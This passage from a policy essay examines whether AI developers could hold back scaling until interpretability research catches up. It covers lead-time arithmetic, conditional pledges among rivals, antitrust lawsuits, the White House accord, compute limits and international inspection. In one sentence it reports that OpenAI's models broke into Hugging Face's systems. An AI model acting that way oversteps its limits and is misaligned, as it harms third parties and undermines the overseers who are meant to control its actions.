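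AI could considerably shorten the research. Anthropic already uses AI to label the features it finds, and in 2025 it was working on automating the search for the chains that connect them. METR found that AI had roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, but that finding applied to improving models on well-specified tasks. Some interpretability tasks are well specified, such as finding a planted flaw. Deciding whether an explanation of a model is complete is much less well specified, and a developer should be wary of letting a model it doesn't understand make that judgement.

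Rivals can use AI assistance too. If it halved both the time interpretability needed and the time a rival needed to catch up, a lone developer would be no better off. AI assistance helps the lone developer only if it speeds up interpretability more than the rival's research. Waiting periods give interpretability a slight advantage because they keep a new model out of capability research while letting safety researchers use it. In the earlier example with a two-month wait, interpretability researchers would work about 26% faster than if they, like capability researchers, had to use the older tools.

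### Which leads are long enough

Let N be the months of research still needed at today's pace, T the months before the condition stops the developer from scaling, and L the months it can then wait before a rival catches up. If research goes s times as fast during the pause, the developer meets its condition in time when

N ≤ T + sL.

The table assumes that the developer pauses immediately, so T is 0. "With faster research" means that the lead is too short at today's pace of research but long enough if s is 2.16, as in Gan's model. Six months is the short end of the horizon Anthropic's interpretability team now plans for, and 13 months takes the company to the end of 2027. The 40 and 100 months are the two ends of the time range in Amodei's bet on an MRI.

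| Time a rival needs to catch up | 6 months of research needed | 13 months needed | 40 months needed | 100 months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | With faster research | No | No | No |
| 12 months | Yes | With faster research | No | No |
| 24 months | Yes | Yes | With faster research | No |

The top row is the most realistic for an American company acting alone. That company could wait for one well-defined result that was already close, such as a method that reliably found planted flaws, but not for a general check-up of its models. The middle row is closer to the position of all American developers pausing together, if China needed a year to catch up.

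In theory, a developer could improve its chances by pausing later. If it scaled for 14 more months, until early 2028, and then used a 12-month lead to do 26 months' worth of research at a faster pace, it would have 40 months of research in total, just about enough for the early end of Amodei's bet. But by then it might be close to superintelligence, and its rivals might be speeding up too. If that cut the lead to six months, the total would fall to 27 months, and the developer would have to resume scaling before interpretability caught up or let a rival go first.

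## Industry agreements and laws that would bind every developer

A developer whose nearest rival is a few months behind cannot wait long for interpretability unless the rival waits too. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies described much the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that now has 1,386 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's "ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that society might need the option to buy time, but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

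The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

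The statement is good evidence that insiders feel this pressure, but weaker evidence that a company cannot resist it. Some of the signatories help decide how fast their companies go, and blaming competition is more comfortable than blaming themselves. Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, unilaterally delayed a training run four months later. The statement also sets no interpretability condition, because it calls for the means to slow down but does not specify when to use them or what would have to happen before developers sped up again. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily, before the government got involved.

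### The White House accord

Two months later, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems, assessments by outsiders, and an independent board committee that reviews the company's progress.

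None of this limits how fast a company may scale. A signatory could find that it barely understood its newest model and start training a stronger one the next day without breaking the accord. The White House also announced no penalties for violating the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding".

The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting. The deadlines are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

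A company could put an interpretability test in its January standards and have the auditor report whether it passed. But the company could keep scaling even if it failed, and so could the other five. Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines did not sign the accord at all.

### A promise that waits for rivals to join

A developer could make a conditional pledge to hold back scaling, which would take effect only once named rivals had made the same pledge. Signing first would put the developer at very little disadvantage, because it could keep scaling until the others joined.

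Suppose three developers, A, B and C, must each either wait for interpretability or continue scaling. All the numbers here are invented. Together the three earn 30 from customers, which they share equally if they all make the same choice. If one waits, it earns 3 and the other two earn 13.5 each. If two wait, they earn 6 each and the third earns 18. Each developer that continues adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which all three would lose 100 each, so it lowers everyone's expected payoff by 4.

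| Developers that wait | Payoff to each that waits | Payoff to each that continues | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −2 | 12% |
| One | −5 | 5.5 | 8% |
| Two | 2 | 14 | 4% |
| All three | 10 | – | 0% |

Without a pledge, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other two do. If both of the others wait, it gets 14 by continuing and 10 by waiting. If only one of the others waits, it gets 5.5 by continuing and 2 by waiting. If neither waits, it gets −2 by continuing and −5 by waiting. So all three continue, and each gets −2.

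Now suppose A and B each promise to wait only if all three sign. If C signs, everyone waits and C gets 10. If C refuses, everyone continues and C gets −2. C should sign, because it can no longer get 14 by continuing while A and B wait.

C might still refuse, perhaps because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. A and B would then be no worse off than before, but nobody would be waiting. They could avoid this by letting the pledge take effect with two signatures. With C outside, A and B would get 2 each instead of −2, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 12% to 4%. But C would now get 14 by staying out and 10 by joining, so it would stay out, and A and B would each rather be the one that stays out. Even if the pledge requires all three signatures, C might refuse because it guesses that A and B would then make a separate deal, since both would gain from one.

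A and B could reduce what C gains by staying out if they agree to take a small step when only the two of them sign and the full step when C signs too. For example, A and B might start by keeping new models out of capability research for 60 days, and the interpretability condition would take effect once C signed. However, A and B would also get less safety if C still stayed out.

If developers each pledge to hold back scaling until interpretability catches up, provided their rivals do the same, their pledges would have to use the same interpretability test. If developer A's pledge takes effect only when B adopts A's test, and B's only when A adopts B's, neither will hold back. The developers would also need to agree on who decides whether a model has passed, or a disagreement about the science could end the arrangement.

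Hassabis and Amodei have spoken favourably of a joint pause, but they haven't specified which developers would have to join, what those developers would have to do or by when, so rivals have no definite offer to accept.

### The antitrust problem

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, with those replies as evidence (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which reduces the value of a subscription. They also cite *Pacing the Frontier* as a sign that the coordination began earlier.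 Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged offence as publicly agreeing to slow down together.

This case may well fail, because the court would have to find that some favourable replies to an essay amounted to an agreement, and the companies have continued to release more capable models since. A firm pact to wait for interpretability would be easier to challenge in court, because it would directly keep better products off the market. A safety motive might not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, and rejected the society's argument that cheap work would endanger the public.

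The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. By the plaintiffs' reasoning, a developer may make its own scaling conditional on interpretability, and may lobby for a law that imposes this condition on every developer, but may not agree on such a condition with its competitors.

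Developers could lower the legal risk by agreeing only on a common interpretability test, leaving each company to decide for itself whether to wait until its models passed. American courts tend to treat joint technical standards more leniently than agreements to limit output. A conditional pledge is harder to defend, because each company openly makes its restraint depend on its competitors'.

Amodei anticipated this problem, writing in the September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Huamani, he wanted the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions. How well this would protect the companies depends on what the government does. Antitrust agencies can announce that they do not intend to sue, but that would not stop private customers like these four from suing. Congress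 could exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law, but if it is willing to legislate, it could impose the limit itself, and the companies would not need an agreement.

### What Amodei wants a law to do

Amodei's September plan had three steps, which could overlap or happen out of order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which he considers the key to checking any later promise about pace. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

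In November Amodei named five elements that he thinks American legislation needs: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a provision for pacing the frontier. Lifland quotes much of the detail. A company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when it began training it, when it began using it internally, and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

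Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. This power would cover training and internal use as well as commercial releases, and the government would have to follow a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. His position has changed considerably since 2025, when he opposed mandatory tests. An agency with this power could in principle refuse to let a company train a stronger model until someone understood its current one, though Amodei does not propose using the power in this way.

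He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, as Mowshowitz reports, and he does not think obeying it should protect a company from liability for harm. If Congress agreed, a state such as California could add its own interpretability condition.

Congress may not pass anything soon. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had already made an earlier task force's proposals obsolete. Interpretability researchers' goals have changed just as quickly, which is a reason to keep the details of an interpretability test out of the statute and let an agency revise them.

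### Limits on compute or proof of safety

Supporters of a common rule disagree about what it should restrict. According to Lifland, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security, while the AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power companies use for AI research.

The AI Futures Project set out several possible rules in August 2026. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies would have to spend all their compute on serving customers. A longer-lasting version might require at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, a tenth of the share that Gan assumes a racing developer spends on capabilities. Outside auditors would check the shares. Companies would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited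 exceptions, so a company that hid capability research there would be giving it to its competitors. Auditors therefore would not have to argue about whether a project was really safety research.

The numbers would need regular adjustment. If a company's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's simulations, 5% of it after about 20 months would equal 50% of the starting amount. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure capabilities and change the minimums when models improve too fast.

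The group also described a rule based directly on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, or about 11% over a year. The group thought a good version of this rule would be ideal, because a company could advance whenever it had a strong case that doing so was safe. But the rule would take longer to prepare, and because risk estimates are subjective, it would be more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. By December the group had argued in a post that rules of this type were not the right way to pace AI at present. Lifland nonetheless supports giving the government the power to block models. He expects any procedure to involve contested judgements, but thinks government oversight is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their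 own profits.

An interpretability condition has the same weakness because it depends on proof, and there is no agreed test to settle disputes. A regulator could enforce a compute limit while scientists were still arguing about it. A compute limit is also easier to correct. If 5% proved too generous, the agency could lower it to 4%. An interpretability test that was too easy would restrain nobody, and one that was far too hard would amount to a ban, which companies would lobby hard to end.

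Compute limits slow a developer just as much whether or not it understands its models. The AI Futures Project calls them imperfect proxies for lowering risk. A company could also meet its 25% with research that was easy to publish but not very useful. An interpretability condition would reward the research people want, because the first developer to pass could resume scaling while its rivals waited. But that advantage would also give the developer a reason to keep its methods secret. A law could deal with this by requiring a developer to publish its methods before it resumed scaling.

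The two approaches could work together. A government could begin with compute limits and reserve part of the safety share for interpretability. Once a reasonable test existed, a developer that passed might get 10% of its compute for capability research instead of 5%. If someone found a way to cheat on the test, the agency could withdraw the bonus and the basic limit would still apply. This seems more promising than making all scaling depend on a test from the start, though it does not guarantee that anyone will understand a model before a developer builds a better one.

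### Whether the rules would favour the companies that ask for them

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that each of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares, and it wanted the government to make its competitors adopt testing and auditing that it had already introduced. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but matters less to him than his commercial ambitions, and expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they hinder it.

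How much a rule protects the leader depends on what it limits. A ceiling on capability would hurt the leader most, because its rivals could keep advancing until they reached the ceiling. Equal compute shares would tend to preserve the current ranking, since a company that was behind could not put extra effort into catching up. An interpretability test would give an advantage to whoever had the best interpretability team, and Anthropic's is one of the strongest. Legislators could reduce that advantage by having an outsider design the test and by paying for interpretability tools that anyone could use. They could also exempt developers well below the frontier, as California's SB 53 exempts small ones, so that a new company would not need an interpretability team before it had a product.

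Karpf argues more broadly that AI companies should not regulate themselves at all. Amodei cites banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. Without that threat, he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent while they work beside company researchers who earn several times as much, and he thinks they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He would like regulators to use the powers they already have instead of waiting for rules that the industry has helped to write, and he cites the argument of Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could be much more aggressive.

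This is a serious problem for the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. It is less serious for the legislation that Amodei outlined two months after Karpf wrote, which would make the evaluators compulsory but would not solve the problem of how they are paid. A government that wanted an interpretability condition would also depend to some extent on company researchers, because many of the people who could write a good test work for the companies that would have to take it. It could still keep those researchers out of decisions about who had passed.

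### Developers in other countries

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue scaling. Amodei answers that the United States is ahead of China and has other ways to restrain it. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills intended to help restrain China.

An American slowdown would also slow China to some extent. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer good algorithms to steal. In Gan's simulation of two countries, the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader. That share comes from his assumptions, not from measurement. If the true share is much lower, an American slowdown would slow China less.

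The choice of rule matters more if China keeps racing. In Gan's simulation, a waiting period for new models raises the risk for the world, as a ceiling on monthly risk does, because it delays the leader mainly towards the end. Minimum compute shares for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly. This is another argument for starting with compute limits, although Gan took several inputs from the AI Futures Project, so his results are not fully independent support for its view.

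Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China still seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. This is in effect a competitor clause for a whole country. The familiar difficulty is that the American government would be judging China's intentions while its own companies pressed it to let them resume.

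A deal that binds every developer is a long way off. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit any developer. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement, has the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040.

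### What inspectors would have to detect

Gan describes how Plan A would be enforced during the pause. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips, audit data centres and make sure that training happened only where they could check it. These measures could catch a large secret training run, but inspectors would find it harder to notice a better algorithm developed on a modest number of chips, or an approved data centre quietly using a new model to improve the next one.

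They would also have to work quickly, since an agreement deters cheating only if the other side can find out and respond before it is too late. In Gan's main example, the limit is 19 months because after that the follower could catch up by cheating in less than 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, about half as long as Plan A's five-year pause. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth signing.

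An interpretability condition would also require inspectors to establish whether each country understood its models. They would probably need access to the models themselves, which a government may regard as some of its most valuable secrets. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger the country that provides it. His own model omits this risk because it includes only the resources that monitoring uses.

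Inspectors could run the test inside the developer's own data centre and take away only the result. They would need to be sure that the model they tested was the one in use and that nobody had tampered with the equipment. Until somebody shows that this works between rivals who distrust each other, an international rule is more likely to limit compute than to require developers to understand their models.

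### Whether acting alone brings a common rule closer

Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the best recent case of a company leading by example. Anthropic committed to them on its own on 12 September. Seventeen days later, six companies promised in an accord to accept outside assessment, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. Amodei notes that the accord called for steps similar to his company's. It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic caused, because the other companies had their own reasons to look responsible. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and Duball credits that incident with prompting the latest push for safety. Outside assessment is also a fairly light burden, and companies might be much slower to copy a rule that stopped them from training models.

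A condition that one developer adopts alone could help more by showing that such a rule is workable. After signing the accord, Trump told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to "get into these models" because they were so complex. A developer could answer that doubt by publishing an interpretability test, its own score, how long it had to wait, and what the wait cost. An agency could then adapt the test instead of inventing one, and legislators could compare the actual delay and cost with the industry's predictions. If a developer failed its test and said so, that would also be useful as evidence that companies do not understand what they are selling.

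The danger is that governments will treat voluntary restraint as a substitute for law, and the accord has already had some of this effect. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said much the same. But Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the matter as settled. Trump already opposed federal legislation before the accord, so it may have changed little, but it has given him a better answer to people who want a law.

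A single company's condition on scaling seems less likely to reassure people than a White House ceremony with six signatories, because its rivals would obviously still be scaling. The company could further reduce the danger of false reassurance by saying from the start that its condition was inadequate without a law and asking legislators for a specific one. Amodei already presents Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards the legislation he wants.

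A condition that the developer later abandoned would be more damaging. Opponents of a law could say that even the most willing company had found the rule impossible to follow, much as Anthropic now says of parts of its old policy. Supporters would reply that the company gave up because its rivals had not stopped, which is why a law was needed. Both readings would be plausible, so a developer that wants to encourage legislation should probably choose a test it has a fair chance of passing. Legislators could defend a similar requirement for everyone if the developer had waited two months and then found nine out of ten planted flaws, but they would find that very hard if it was still waiting after two years with nothing to show.
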